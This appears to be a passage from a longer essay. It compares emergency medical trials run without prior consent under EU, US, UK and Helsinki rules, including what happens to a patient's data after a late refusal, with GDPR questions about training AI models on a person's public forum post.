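*Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that resuscitation research in the United States had almost stopped for nearly four years before new federal rules allowed it to resume in 1996. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees drug trials, described its rule as a "narrow exception" in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). The rule is usually called the exception from informed consent. *Research Without Consent* found that researchers had seldom used it by 2003.

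The current text of the eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the main decision to an institutional review board, the American counterpart of an ethics committee. A licensed doctor who belongs to the board or advises it, and has no other part in the trial, must agree. The board must find that patients' lives are in danger, that available treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and that doctors need valid evidence to learn what works. A sudden injury that is serious but not life-threatening could qualify under Article 35 but not under the American rule.

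Consent must also be infeasible for three reasons: the patients' medical condition prevents them from giving it, treatment must start before a legally authorized representative could consent, and researchers have no reasonable way to identify likely participants in advance. The last requirement would normally rule out a trial on a complication of planned surgery, because surgeons could ask their patients before the operation. The board must also find that researchers could not practicably carry out the trial without the exception.

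Under the American rules, taking part must offer the prospect of direct benefit, supported by animal and other preclinical studies. The risks must be reasonable given what doctors know about the condition, the standard therapy and the experimental treatment. This limit is looser than the EU's minimal risk requirement. If most patients would otherwise die, a treatment with serious side effects could pass the American test, though those side effects might rule it out in Europe.

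The researchers must define the therapeutic window from scientific evidence and commit to trying to reach a representative within it. If they reach one and there is time, they ask for consent, using a procedure and a form the board has approved. If no representative is reasonably available, they try to contact another family member and ask whether that person objects. Tom's brother, for example, might have no legal authority to consent for him but could still object. The researchers report these efforts to the board when it reviews the trial again.

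The rule also adds public safeguards that Article 35 lacks:

- Before the trial, researchers or the board consult representatives of the communities where it will run and from which patients will come.
- The researchers publicly disclose their plans, with the risks and expected benefits, before they enroll anyone.
- After the trial, they publish its results and the demographic make-up of the participants.
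- An independent data monitoring committee oversees the trial. Such committees typically review results as they come in and can recommend stopping early.

Community consultation lets people comment on a trial before anyone knows who will be enrolled. It can reveal that a trial is badly designed or carries a risk that residents find unacceptable. But the rule doesn't set a minimum level of support, and the community can't consent on Tom's behalf, just as other people's approval couldn't permit the use of Nora's forum post. The rule also doesn't require a register where residents who read the announcement could refuse in advance.

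Other provisions make it harder to get a weak trial approved. The sponsor, usually the company or institution behind the trial, must file a separate application with the FDA stating that the trial may include people unable to consent. If a board rejects the trial, it must give written reasons, and the sponsor must promptly pass them to the FDA and to other boards reviewing the same or a substantially equivalent study.

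Once Tom is in the trial, a European investigator has to seek his consent, while the American rule in effect gives him an opt-out. The American board must ensure that someone tells him about his inclusion at the earliest feasible opportunity, explains the trial and makes clear that he can leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits. If he is still incapacitated, his representative or, failing that, a family member gets this information, and Tom must be told too if he recovers. An American investigator may still ask him to sign a form, but the rule doesn't require his consent for him to continue. If he learns of the trial and doesn't respond, he can stay in it.

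### Helsinki and the United Kingdom

The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (1964), the medical profession's best-known statement of research ethics, first allowed emergency research without prior consent in 2000. Under the 2024 revision, researchers may include people who cannot consent only if the condition that prevents consent is a necessary characteristic of the group being studied. Researchers must ask a legally authorized representative for consent. If no representative is available and the research can't wait, they may proceed if the protocol states the reasons for involving such patients and an ethics committee has approved the study. They must then seek consent as soon as possible to keep the patient in the study, and must obtain it from the representative or from a patient who has regained capacity.

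UK law had no emergency exception for drug trials until December 2006. TROICA, a trial of a clot-dissolving drug given during resuscitation from cardiac arrest, could not at first include UK patients. Sahan, Channon and colleagues (2016), in *Refining the Enrolment Process in Emergency Medicine Research*, credit the trial with prompting the change. The drug made no significant difference, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

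*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Amendment (No.2) Regulations 2006* created an exception for adults who lack capacity, and a 2008 amendment extended it to children. The patient must need urgent treatment, and the trial must require urgent action. It must not be reasonably practicable to meet the usual conditions, such as obtaining a legal representative's consent, and an ethics committee must have approved the procedure. *Application and interpretation*, the part of the regulations containing the exception, bars any adult who refused to take part before losing capacity. It also lets the doctor mainly responsible for the patient's treatment act as the representative if no suitable relative is available and the doctor has no connection with the trial.

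The Health Research Authority's *Guidance on changes to the clinical trials regulations* confirms that new rules have applied in all four UK nations since April 28, 2026. *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* left the emergency exception almost unchanged, replacing "subjects" with "participants" and removing a reference to appeal panels.

The exception itself doesn't require researchers to seek consent afterwards. Before the reform, Pattinson suggested that the patient's right to withdraw might imply such a duty. The argument for a duty is stronger now, because the 2025 amendments require trials to follow the principles of the Declaration of Helsinki unless this would breach the regulations. The amendments also no longer tie trials to the Declaration's 1996 version, which had no emergency provision, though the new definition doesn't name the 2024 revision.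 Trials must also follow the principles of an international guideline on good clinical practice, under which, as Pattinson describes it, researchers should ask for consent to continue.

| | Which emergencies | Risk limit in the emergency provision | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Sudden life-threatening or other serious condition | Minimal, compared with standard treatment | Investigator seeks consent to continue |
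| US | Life-threatening, with unproven or unsatisfactory treatments | Reasonable, given the condition and the alternatives | Researchers inform the patient, who may leave |
| UK | Urgent treatment in a trial that needs urgent action | None in the exception itself | No express duty in the exception; wider principles point to asking |
| Helsinki, 2024 | Research that can't wait for a representative | None in the emergency paragraph; others cover risk | Researchers obtain consent to remain |

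### Why these conditions justify acting first

The main justification for enrolling Tom is that nobody can ask him now, and by the time he wakes up, the drug will be useless or harmful. Pattinson cites a study of cardiac arrest outside hospitals in which, early on, each minute's delay in defibrillation reduced survival by more than 20%. Tom could also benefit from the treatment, and the limit on risk means he should lose little if he would have refused. A developer that trained on Nora's post could not claim that she was unconscious or that her health depended on acting quickly.

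Fairness is another argument for enrolling patients before asking. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* reports that only 2.6% of the patients in a UK intensive care trial could give informed consent. If researchers studied only patients who could consent, doctors would have to treat everyone else with unproven methods, as they did with steroids for head injuries.

However, Pattinson shows that the patient's own interests don't fully justify the research. A doctor facing two treatments could choose the one that seems better for Tom. A trial assigns his treatment at random and may add blood tests or a review of his records, and Tom might object to research on principle. If his interests always came first, the doctor should treat him without enrolling him. So part of the reason for enrolling him is to benefit other patients.

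Genuine uncertainty about the treatment reduces this conflict. If Tom's doctor has no good reason to prefer the drug to salt water, assigning him at random doesn't knowingly give him worse care. He then contributes to other people mainly through the extra tests and the use of his information. The EU's limit on burden is meant to keep that contribution small. Pattinson still wants stronger protection against researchers' conflicts of interest and suggests trying out central control over the design of emergency trials.

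### Patients who are awake but overwhelmed

This justification is weaker when the patient can talk. Someone having a heart attack may be conscious but in severe pain, terrified or drowsy from opiates. The UK exception covers children and incapacitated adults, so it doesn't apply to an adult who can still decide. Article 35, however, seems to allow for people who could understand the trial if there were time to explain it. It requires that urgency leave the patient unable to consent beforehand, and its rules for afterwards include patients who are neither incapacitated nor minors.

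The HALT-IT trial tested tranexamic acid for severe bleeding in the gut, which *Effects of a high-dose 24-h infusion of tranexamic acid on death* calls a "frightening experience" that can impair decisions. Researchers sought written consent from fully competent patients and turned to a relative or professional representative if a patient's capacity was impaired. If neither could consent, they enrolled the patient, explained the trial as soon as possible afterwards and asked for consent to further data collection.

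Sahan and colleagues think that dividing patients into those with and without capacity is too simple, because capacity comes in degrees. A patient might fail a formal test of capacity but still notice that something unusual is happening and not want it. They propose that researchers briefly explain the study, its risks and its benefits to every conscious patient and offer a choice. Patients with capacity can give brief spoken consent. If capacity is unclear, researchers treat a word or gesture as agreement or refusal and leave out anyone who refuses. A nurse or other health worker from outside the research team watches, helps interpret the response and records it. Full written consent follows once the emergency is over.

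In the United States, *Emergency Care Research and Exception from Informed Consent* similarly favors giving patients a chance to decline when some conversation is possible but informed consent is not. A shorter explanation doesn't have to slow a trial down. *Brief Consent Methods Enable Rapid Enrollment in Acute Stroke Trial* describes TICH-2, a trial for bleeding in the brain that developed its consent procedures with stroke survivors.

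This approach sensibly gives a refusal more weight than an agreement. A frightened patient who nods after hearing two sentences has not understood the trial, so researchers still need to ask again later. A patient who refuses may not have understood it either, but the researchers lose only one participant, and the patient still gets ordinary treatment. If a trial drug later proves effective, some of those who refused will have missed a benefit, but competent patients take the same risk when they decline a trial.

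### Is "deferred consent" the right name?

*Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research* points out that by the time researchers ask for "deferred consent", they have usually assigned the treatment, given it and collected data. Patients then generally consent to further data collection. Critics say the term disguises research without consent, because it suggests that patients eventually consent to what the doctors did.

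Researchers use several other terms. *Fifteen-minute consultation* (Woolfall, Frith and colleagues, 2015) uses "research without prior consent", with "deferred consent" in brackets. *A Scoping Review on Bioethics Challenges of Conducting Clinical Research* also lists "delayed consent" and "consent to continued participation". The last term fits Article 35 best because it names what the patient is deciding.

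Alcock, Blackwood and colleagues (2026) defend the practice under its older name in *Deferred consent in emergency neurocritical research*. They argue that it preserves autonomy and can spare relatives a difficult request while they are in shock. "Deferred" also makes clear that researchers still have to ask, which "research without consent" does not. But the word is misleading, because a deferred payment eventually covers the whole bill, whereas Tom's signature on Thursday never covers Monday's infusion.

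All six conditions in Article 35 concern what the investigator can know or reasonably expect when the trial begins, so the patient's later answer doesn't justify enrollment. If the conditions are met when the investigator enrolls Tom on Monday, the enrollment is lawful even if he refuses to continue on Thursday. But if his wife was his legal representative and nobody asked her even though there was time, his signature on Thursday would not make the enrollment lawful.

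## What happens in a trial when the late answer is no?

Suppose Tom hears about the trial on Thursday and refuses to continue. The investigator must stop giving him the trial drug and stop taking blood samples for the trial, while his doctors go on treating his injuries. But the trial's records already show which treatment he got on Monday and how he has done since. A refusal always ends a patient's participation, but whether it also removes the data depends on the country and often on the trial's own protocol.

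### Objecting and withdrawing

The European Union's clinical trials regulation treats patients who consent and then withdraw differently from patients who never consent. Under Article 28(3), a patient who has consented can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. Researchers can still use the data they obtained under her consent before she withdrew.

Tom never consented, so that rule doesn't cover the data from Monday to Thursday. Under Article 35(3), he can object to the use of data researchers already hold, but he has to raise the objection himself. If he says only that he wants to leave, the article doesn't require researchers to delete his data. It also doesn't specify what they must do if he objects.

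The European Commission's non-binding *Question and Answers on the interplay between the Clinical Trials Regulation* and the EU's general data protection law explains why researchers may keep data after a patient leaves a trial. A patient's consent to join a trial is separate from the legal basis for processing the data. In emergency trials, that basis is the public interest or the researchers' legitimate interests, and neither depends on the patient's agreement. Withdrawal also doesn't cancel legal duties such as reporting a serious adverse reaction to the authorities. The same presumably applies to a refusal like Tom's.

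American patients have less control over their data. In *Data Retention When Subjects Withdraw from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials*, the FDA (2008) states that data collected before a patient withdraws stay in the study database and "may not be removed". The guidance expressly applies this rule to emergency trials that enroll people without consent. The investigator may ask Tom for permission to keep following his recovery. If he says no, the investigator can't open his medical records for the trial but may still check public records to see whether he is alive.

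The University of Utah IRB's *Withdrawing from FDA-Regulated Clinical Trials* accordingly tells researchers that a consent form must not offer to remove the data. HHS (2010) is less strict for research that the US health department conducts or funds, where investigators may keep and analyze data they have already collected. If the FDA also regulates the trial, HHS refers investigators to the FDA's guidance.

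When the FDA created the emergency exception in 1996, it had already rejected a commenter's request to let a patient's representative keep the patient's data out of the review. The agency wrote that "the fact of having been in an investigation cannot be taken back". Monday's infusion cannot be taken back, but Tom's file is a stored copy that staff can find and delete, unlike the influence of a forum post on a model's weights. The case for keeping the file therefore depends on the FDA's other reason, that removing it could hide an important effect of the drug and bias the results.

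### Trials that erase data and trials that keep them

Swiss law requires researchers to destroy the data of patients who refuse consent, even if they refuse after the trial procedures. *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial* (Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues, 2020) describes how this affected CERTA, a trial that compared continuous and brief monitoring of brain activity in patients with impaired consciousness. The researchers lost the data of 27 of their 402 patients because 24 patients or their relatives refused and three consent forms never arrived. They also couldn't study why people had refused.

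The protocol of CONFIDENCE, a Dutch trial on removing excess fluid from ventilated patients, also provides for destroying all study data if a patient declines, according to *Effect of lung ultrasound-guided fluid deresuscitation on duration of ventilation*. DUMAS, a stroke trial, keeps an anonymized register of every patient's brain bleeds and death in hospital, but erases the rest of a patient's data if they refuse. *Dual thrombolytic therapy with mutant pro-urokinase and small bolus alteplase* explains that patients who suffer serious side effects might be more likely to refuse, so erasing everything could make a dangerous treatment look safe. This seems a good compromise, since the register covers the most serious harms and doesn't identify the person who refused.

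Other trials keep the data unless someone asks for it to be removed. *A randomised crossover trial of staff time with proned patients* sets out this rule for patients in intensive care, and *Protocolized Evaluation of Permissive Blood Pressure Targets Versus Usual Care (PRESSURE)*, an analysis plan, sets it out for a trial in which parents decide for their children. If parents refuse access to medical records but don't ask for removal, the PRESSURE researchers keep the data they have and still collect a minimal set, including the trial's main outcome.

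Under such a rule, people who say no to the trial may wrongly assume that they have also said no to the use of their data. Investigators can avoid this by asking about the trial and the data separately. Where consent is the legal basis for processing the data, the European Commission similarly recommends that investigators find out whether a patient who withdraws is leaving only the trial or also wants the processing to stop.

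### How missing patients distort the result

In a hypothetical trial with two groups of 500 patients, 150 die in the first group and 100 die in the second, which gets a new treatment. The death rates are 30% and 20%, so the treatment saves 10 people in every 100.

Now suppose that 80% of the deaths in each group came before anyone could ask for consent, and that the researchers must leave those patients out. They lose 120 people from the first group and 80 from the second:

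- first group: (150 − 120) / (500 − 120) = 30 / 380, or about 7.9%
- second group: (100 − 80) / (500 − 80) = 20 / 420, or about 4.8%

The treatment now seems to save only about three people in every 100, and the evidence is much weaker. If the treatment made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the original one in fewer than 0.1% of trials, but a gap as large as the remaining one in about 7%, which is above the 5% limit researchers commonly use.

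The figure of 80% is realistic for the deadliest emergencies. INCEPTION, a Dutch trial, compared ordinary resuscitation after cardiac arrest with resuscitation using a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent*, Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues (2026) followed up 88 of the trial's patients. Of the 71 who died, 57 died before anyone had consented.

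The distortion can be worse if a treatment changes when people die. Suppose 150 patients die in each group, but the new treatment delays many of the deaths, so that 40% of them come before anyone can ask for consent, compared with 80% in the other group. If the patients who died before anyone could ask are left out, the death rate appears to be about 20% with the new treatment and 8% without it. The new treatment would look deadlier only because more of the patients who died in that group lived long enough to be asked.

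Guinchard and colleagues cite a Dutch intensive care trial of 348 patients in which the adjusted analysis found a statistically significant benefit. The benefit was no longer significant when the analysis excluded the 59 patients whose consent was missing, most of whom had died early. They were only 17% of the patients, too few for the smaller sample alone to explain the change.

Refusals can have the opposite effect and raise the measured death rate. CERTA lost only survivors' data to refusal, so the trial's mortality looked higher than it was. The effect is usually small. If a tenth of the survivors in the imaginary trial refused and the researchers erased their data, the death rates would rise from 30% and 20% to about 32% and 22%, and the gap would hardly change.

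Refusals damage a trial's results more when they depend on how the treatment went. The FDA worries about patients who leave because a drug failed or harmed them, and about unscrupulous companies that encourage such patients to withdraw. These are good reasons to keep a record of serious harms, as DUMAS does, but they don't show that researchers need a refuser's whole file. The statistical case is much stronger for including patients who died before anyone could ask for their consent, and those patients haven't refused.

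### When the patient dies before anyone asks

Article 35 doesn't cover patients who die before consent is obtained. According to the European Commission, EU data protection law no longer applies to their data after death, and national law may set the conditions for using the data. Eussen and colleagues explain that Dutch law waives consent in such cases. In CERTA, the Swiss ethics committee allowed researchers to keep data from patients who had died early or whose relatives they could not reach. The final analysis included 368 patients, 134 of them without anyone's consent.

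Jansen, Kompanje and Bakker (2009), in *Deferred proxy consent*, recommend using the data whenever the study procedures end before the relatives can be properly approached, provided researchers protect the patient's privacy. *The Importance of Using Deferred Proxy Consent in Emergency Clinical Research* also opposes asking relatives for consent after a death, because it would burden them. But it recommends discarding all of a patient's data if a representative withdraws consent, to avoid bias. The imaginary trial suggests that this selective removal causes bias instead.

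Researchers can tell relatives about a trial without asking them to make the decision. In DUMAS, they inform the representative of a patient who has died but offer no opt-out. United Kingdom law doesn't require researchers to inform the representative. Doughty, Deja and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing communication with bereaved relatives about emergency and critical care trials (ENHANCE)*, screened 21 trials and found a plan for telling bereaved relatives in only two, although 11 of the others had stopped recruiting or had no protocol available.

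An official called 11 relatives of patients who had died in those two trials. Eight had not known about the research, and six wanted to hear more. The researchers also interviewed 18 bereaved relatives, most of whom wanted the chance to find out. Some feared that an unexpected disclosure would add to a family's distress. One doctor described a family who learned of the trial and directed their anger at it. The case ended in a difficult inquest and the loss of an experienced research nurse. Doughty and colleagues suggest that staff first ask relatives whether they want to know if the patient took part in research. This protects people who would rather not hear, and makes a family that later requests the medical records less likely to suspect that the hospital hid something.

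### How often people refuse

Refusal rates vary widely. Some of the trials in the table come from a comparison by Guinchard and colleagues. The figures for ICONIC, which tested oxygen levels for ventilated patients, come from *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent* (van der Wal, Grim and colleagues, 2024). Those for SafeBoosC-III, a trial in extremely premature babies, come from *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III*.

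| Trial | What researchers sought | Refusals and withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| SAMUKeppra (France, prolonged seizures) | A relative's consent or a doctor's authorization first, then the patient's written consent | 47 of 203 (23%) |
| ICONIC (Netherlands and Italy) | Consent afterwards, mostly within five days | 125 of 789 (16%) |
| CERTA (Switzerland) | A relative's consent afterwards, then the patient's | 27 of 402 (7%), including three missing forms |
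| SafeBoosC-III, babies enrolled before consent | Parents' consent afterwards | 18 of 504 (4%) |
| Cooling after cardiac arrest (France) | No consent; relatives received information | 3 of 548 (0.5%) |

Guinchard and colleagues note that refusals are rarer where researchers only have to inform relatives or can accept spoken consent. A low refusal rate may therefore mean that few people objected, or that few had a clear chance to object. But the form of consent can't explain all the variation in refusals. Another French trial of prolonged seizures used much the same procedure as SAMUKeppra, and only two of its 270 patients refused or withdrew.

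In SafeBoosC-III, parents who had consented beforehand withdrew three of 1,082 babies, or 0.3%, compared with the 4% of late refusals. This doesn't mean that asking late makes people less willing, because parents who object when asked first keep their babies out of the trial entirely. If researchers ask afterwards, those babies are already in it, and the parents learn that doctors enrolled their child in research they don't approve of. A Danish ethics board rejected deferred consent for this trial because parents are generally able to decide even just after such a birth.

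### What patients and relatives think

Most people accept deferred consent when researchers ask about it. *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting* (Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd, 2022) reviewed 27 studies. Acceptance ranged from 50% to 95.6% even among the studies with favorable results. Support was strongest for low-risk research on urgent treatments that might help the patient. *Attitudes Towards Clinical Research in Acute Illness* also reports largely positive views in two national surveys in Sweden, three years apart.

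The highest figure, 95.6%, comes from NICE-SUGAR, a trial of blood sugar targets in intensive care. It is the share of respondents who said they would have agreed to take part if asked beforehand. A person can say that and still think researchers should have asked. In ICONIC, 89% of respondents said they would have agreed beforehand, but only 61% were content that the study had started without their consent. Another 25% were neutral, and 1% were not content. The level of support measured among the same people can therefore vary widely with the question.

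ESCAPE, which tested the mechanical removal of blood clots in stroke patients, is at the other end, with 78% of respondents opposing enrollment by deferred consent. Fitzpatrick and colleagues suggest that the risk of the procedure may explain this, and in every study that varied the risk in hypothetical scenarios, support fell as the risk rose. But only 33 of the 56 people enrolled this way in ESCAPE answered the first survey. INCEPTION tested an even more invasive treatment, and 26 of the 32 patients and relatives who answered approved. That survey was also small and took place more than four years after the resuscitations, so neither result is strong evidence about risky trials in general.

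These surveys mostly miss the people with the most reason to object. The dead can't answer, and researchers seldom survey those who refused. Van der Wal and colleagues sent their questionnaire to 362 ICONIC survivors and received 197 replies, but they could not include the 125 people who had refused. If non-respondents felt the same as respondents, and none of those who refused were content, the share who were content would fall from 61% to about 45%. That is a rough worst case, since someone can refuse a trial without objecting to how it enrolled them. Respondents with a better quality of life were also more likely to be content, which suggests that people judge the procedure partly by how well they recovered.

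Many people also approve of something they don't remember. In ICONIC, 59% of respondents had not known they were in the study. Of the 61 who had signed a consent form themselves, only 21 remembered giving consent. Two respondents wrote that they had felt forced to agree because the study had already begun. Although only two people said this, their comments show how a late request can pressure someone even if the investigator is polite and the patient is free to leave.

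Other people approve because they misunderstand what a trial is. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report that patients often believed doctors had enrolled them for their own good and chosen the most suitable treatment. Support fell considerably when researchers made clear that treatments were assigned at random. *Qualitative evaluation of a deferred consent process in paediatric emergency research* (Furyk, McBain-Rigg and colleagues, 2017) reports similar confusion in interviews with 39 Australian parents who had recently taken a sick child to an emergency department. Most supported deferred consent, but they often confused research with ordinary care, and some supported it only if it would help their child. None of the children had been in a trial, so the parents were judging an imagined case.

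Asking beforehand doesn't guarantee understanding either. In a trial for heavy bleeding after childbirth, women who had signed during the emergency said they could have been "signing my mortgage away". In another study in the review, 62% of intensive care patients agreed that a request to join research was stressful. These findings support waiting for a calmer moment to explain the trial, but the explanation has to include the random assignment, or the patient will approve of something that didn't happen.

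The review also found majority support for using data that researchers had gathered before a refusal, with 62% of respondents in favor in one survey. But such surveys mostly record what other people think should happen to a refuser's data. They can help an ethics committee choose a default rule, but they don't show what Tom wants done with his own file.

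## Does data protection law accept permission given after training?

EU law lets a doctor enroll Tom in an emergency trial before anyone consents, but only because a specific article allows it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has no such article for AI training. If Nora lives in the EU, the developer that trained on her forum post is a controller, meaning it decides why and how to process personal data. It needs a legal basis for each act of processing, which includes collecting, storing, using and deleting data. Article 6 lists six possible bases, including consent. Most AI developers rely on another, called legitimate interests, which doesn't require anyone's permission.

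### Consent has to come first

Under the GDPR, consent means that a person freely and unambiguously agrees to a specific use after learning what it involves. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The definition doesn't mention timing, but Article 6 allows processing based on consent only if the person "has given" it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded from this wording in its 2020 guidelines on consent that consent must come before the processing starts. If Nora consents in 2026, her consent can't be the legal basis for training done in 2024.

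Nora didn't consent by posting in public, either. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board opened for public comment in July, explain that people don't agree to scraping, the automated copying of web pages, by posting something on an open web page. They also don't consent just because the website's operator hasn't used robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away.

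Withdrawing consent also affects only later processing. Suppose Nora had agreed in 2023 and changed her mind in 2026. Article 7(3) lets her withdraw at any time, but her withdrawal doesn't make the 2024 training unlawful. The developer must stop using her data, and Article 17 requires it to erase the data if it has no other legal basis. It can delete the post from its dataset, but whether it must also do something about the trained model depends on whether the model contains her data, which regulators disagree about. The GDPR has no rule under which later consent makes earlier processing lawful.

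The right to withdraw is one reason developers avoid relying on consent. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, so a developer that relied on the consent of 10 million people would have to be ready to stop using any one person's data at short notice. A simpler reason, according to the EDPB, is that a company scraping the web has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually can't identify them beforehand.

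A developer also can't ask for consent as a courtesy and then ignore a refusal. In its 2020 guidelines, the EDPB called it fundamentally unfair to tell people that processing depends on their consent when the controller is relying on another legal basis. A letter asking Nora to consent to the continued use of a model would mislead her if the developer planned to keep using it whatever she replied.

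### The three-part test for legitimate interests

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which Ireland's regulator requested, explains how authorities should apply the legitimate interests basis to AI models. To rely on this basis, the developer must pass three tests.

The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Building a chatbot to assist users can qualify, so developers rarely fail this test.

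The processing must also be necessary, which it isn't if the developer could reach the same goal just as effectively in a less intrusive way. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses in training text with invented ones, which suits language models because the real ones seldom matter. A model might learn something useful about medicine or English from Nora's account of starting dialysis, but not from her email address.

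Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest. Authorities consider how private the data are, how many people the processing affects, what could happen to them and what they could reasonably expect. Under the draft guidelines, users of a content-sharing platform can expect AI developers to copy what they upload if the platform is open to everyone and warns them about scraping, but not if it blocks scrapers and rules out AI development in its terms. Nora posted in 2015, years before today's chatbots, and nobody had told her about scraping. The EDPB accepts that people may now know that others reuse what they publish, but not that they can expect reuse for every purpose and every kind of data.

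People can expect a use of their data without agreeing to it, just as someone who lives above a bar expects noise and may still mind it. This test therefore doesn't require the forecast of consent that Chwang describes, and a developer could pass it while knowing that some people would refuse.

A developer that would otherwise lose the balancing test can add safeguards. The opinion mentions these, among others:

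- leaving a reasonable time between collecting the data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights;
- offering an unconditional opt-out from the start;
- erasing data on request even where the GDPR doesn't require it;
- letting people report that a model has reproduced their data, so that the developer can test ways of removing them.

Safeguards that the law already requires don't count as extra. The first two also have to be in place before training, since a waiting period doesn't help someone whose post is already in the model.

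In one example from the draft guidelines, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no measures to protect them, can't rely on legitimate interests. In another, a developer of a text model may generally rely on them if it uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public, leaves out copyrighted work unless the law allows its use, limits memorization, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. Few large web datasets would meet those content restrictions without a lot of filtering.

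A controller should complete the whole assessment at the outset. The assessment, like the six conditions for emergency trials, concerns what the controller knew or could expect when it acted. Nora's reply two years later can't make up for an assessment that the developer got wrong or never made, but it could be relevant to a new assessment of the model's continued use.

### Objecting and asking for erasure

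People can object under Article 21 when a controller processes their data on the basis of legitimate interests. Nora has to give grounds relating to her own situation, for example that an employer might learn about her kidney disease. The developer must then stop processing her data unless it shows that it has compelling grounds that override her interests or needs the data for legal claims. If Nora doesn't object, the developer keeps processing her data, whereas a European investigator has to ask Tom for his consent.

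Article 17 gives Nora a right to erasure in several situations, including when her objection succeeds and when the controller has processed her data unlawfully. A successful objection ends lawful processing from that point on, without implying that the developer did anything wrong in 2024. Nora can claim that the past training was unlawful even if she has never objected.

Both rights are much easier to exercise before training than after. In the draft guidelines, the EDPB writes that personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" with current technology. It lists this difficulty among the consequences for the people affected, which count against the developer in the balancing test. That seems right, because the developer knew about the difficulty when it decided to train. If the difficulty counted only in the developer's favor when someone asked for erasure, the developer would benefit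 from having chosen a method it can't reverse.

The EDPB therefore suggests letting people object before a developer collects anything, for instance through an opt-out list. To join one, Nora would have to know that the developer exists and give it information that identifies her on the websites concerned. The developer may never contact her, because the GDPR lets a controller publish a general notice instead if contacting people individually is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

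The draft guidelines give an example on each side of that line. A developer that scrapes 20 years of social media and forum pages without direct identifiers can publish a notice on its website. One that collects two years of discussions in a closed group of 5,000 people, with full names and email addresses, must inform each of them. Nora's case falls between the two, because her post includes her name and address but was collected in a crawl of the whole web. In the first example, the developer also excluded pages that directly identified people. If Nora's page had been excluded in the same way, her post would not be in the training data and the developer would not need to ask her permission.

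A developer may reply that it doesn't know which data are Nora's. Under Article 11, a controller that doesn't need to identify people doesn't have to handle access and erasure requests until the person supplies enough information to find the data. The exemption covers Articles 15 to 20, so it doesn't apply to the right to object in Article 21. In practice, though, Nora would still have to help the developer find her post.

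### Health data

Nora wrote about dialysis, and Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its exceptions applies. Legitimate interests is not one of those exceptions, so the developer needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9.

Explicit consent is one exception, but it too would have to precede the training. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly" made public. The EU's Court of Justice has asked whether the person intended, explicitly and by a clear affirmative action, to make the data accessible to everyone. If Nora's forum was open and she knew it, she may have met that standard. If she thought that only other patients could read it, she probably didn't. The court has also ruled that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, it may not process any of the data if even one sensitive item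 has no exception. Taken literally, that rule would make most web-scale training unlawful.

In the draft guidelines, the EDPB looks to a 2019 judgment about search engines for a way around this. The court held that the prohibition applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", and only once it has checked a page after a person's request. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to AI training if the scraping resembles a search engine's work in relevant ways and the developer collects sensitive data only incidentally and can't reliably tell beforehand which data are sensitive.

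The developer must also take protective measures at every stage. It must filter out sensitive data, exclude websites that typically contain them, and delete any that get through as soon as someone identifies them, including when a person makes a plausible request. It must then train the model to resist extraction, test whether it does, and add output filters. If sensitive data still appear in answers, the developer must block them immediately and, in the longer term, consider machine unlearning. The EDPB expects unlearning to become an alternative to filters or retraining if the methods can guarantee deletion.

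This would allow a developer to keep sensitive data in a model's weights for now, as long as users can't extract the data. It's a practical compromise, but it leaves people relying on filters that anyone with a copy of the weights can remove. It also may not help Nora's developer. A forum for kidney patients consists almost entirely of health data, so it looks like the kind of site the developer should have excluded from the start.

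### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Nora has rights over the model only if the model itself contains data about her. If it contains nobody's personal data, it is legally anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to storing it.

In its 2024 opinion, the EDPB rejects the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Training can leave information "absorbed" in the weights, and in its view the mathematical form doesn't matter if someone can get the information back out. For a model to count as anonymous, two likelihoods must be insignificant for every person whose data went into it:

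- that someone extracts the person's data directly from the model, even with some uncertainty;
- that someone obtains them through queries, on purpose or by accident.

Both depend on the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The assessment covers direct access to the model, so an output filter alone isn't enough. An authority may demand more from a published model than from one that only a company's employees can access. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. If the developer can't document its claim, the authority can find the developer in breach of its duty to demonstrate compliance.

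The EDPB treats some models as personal data by design, such as a voice generator fine-tuned to imitate a particular person. It calls for a case-by-case assessment of the rest.

Hamburg's data protection authority had reached the opposite conclusion in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data. It said that neither a token, which may be only a fragment of a word, nor a weight refers to anybody. It contrasted them with identifiers such as IP addresses, which courts have treated as personal data because they can lead to a particular person. The authority also argued that a model that outputs a true detail may have put it together by chance, and that the attacks researchers use may take more effort than the law regards as reasonable.

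Under Hamburg's view, people can't demand that a developer correct or erase anything in the model itself, although they keep these rights over what a chatbot receives and produces. It also follows that later use of the model can be lawful even if the developer broke the law during training.

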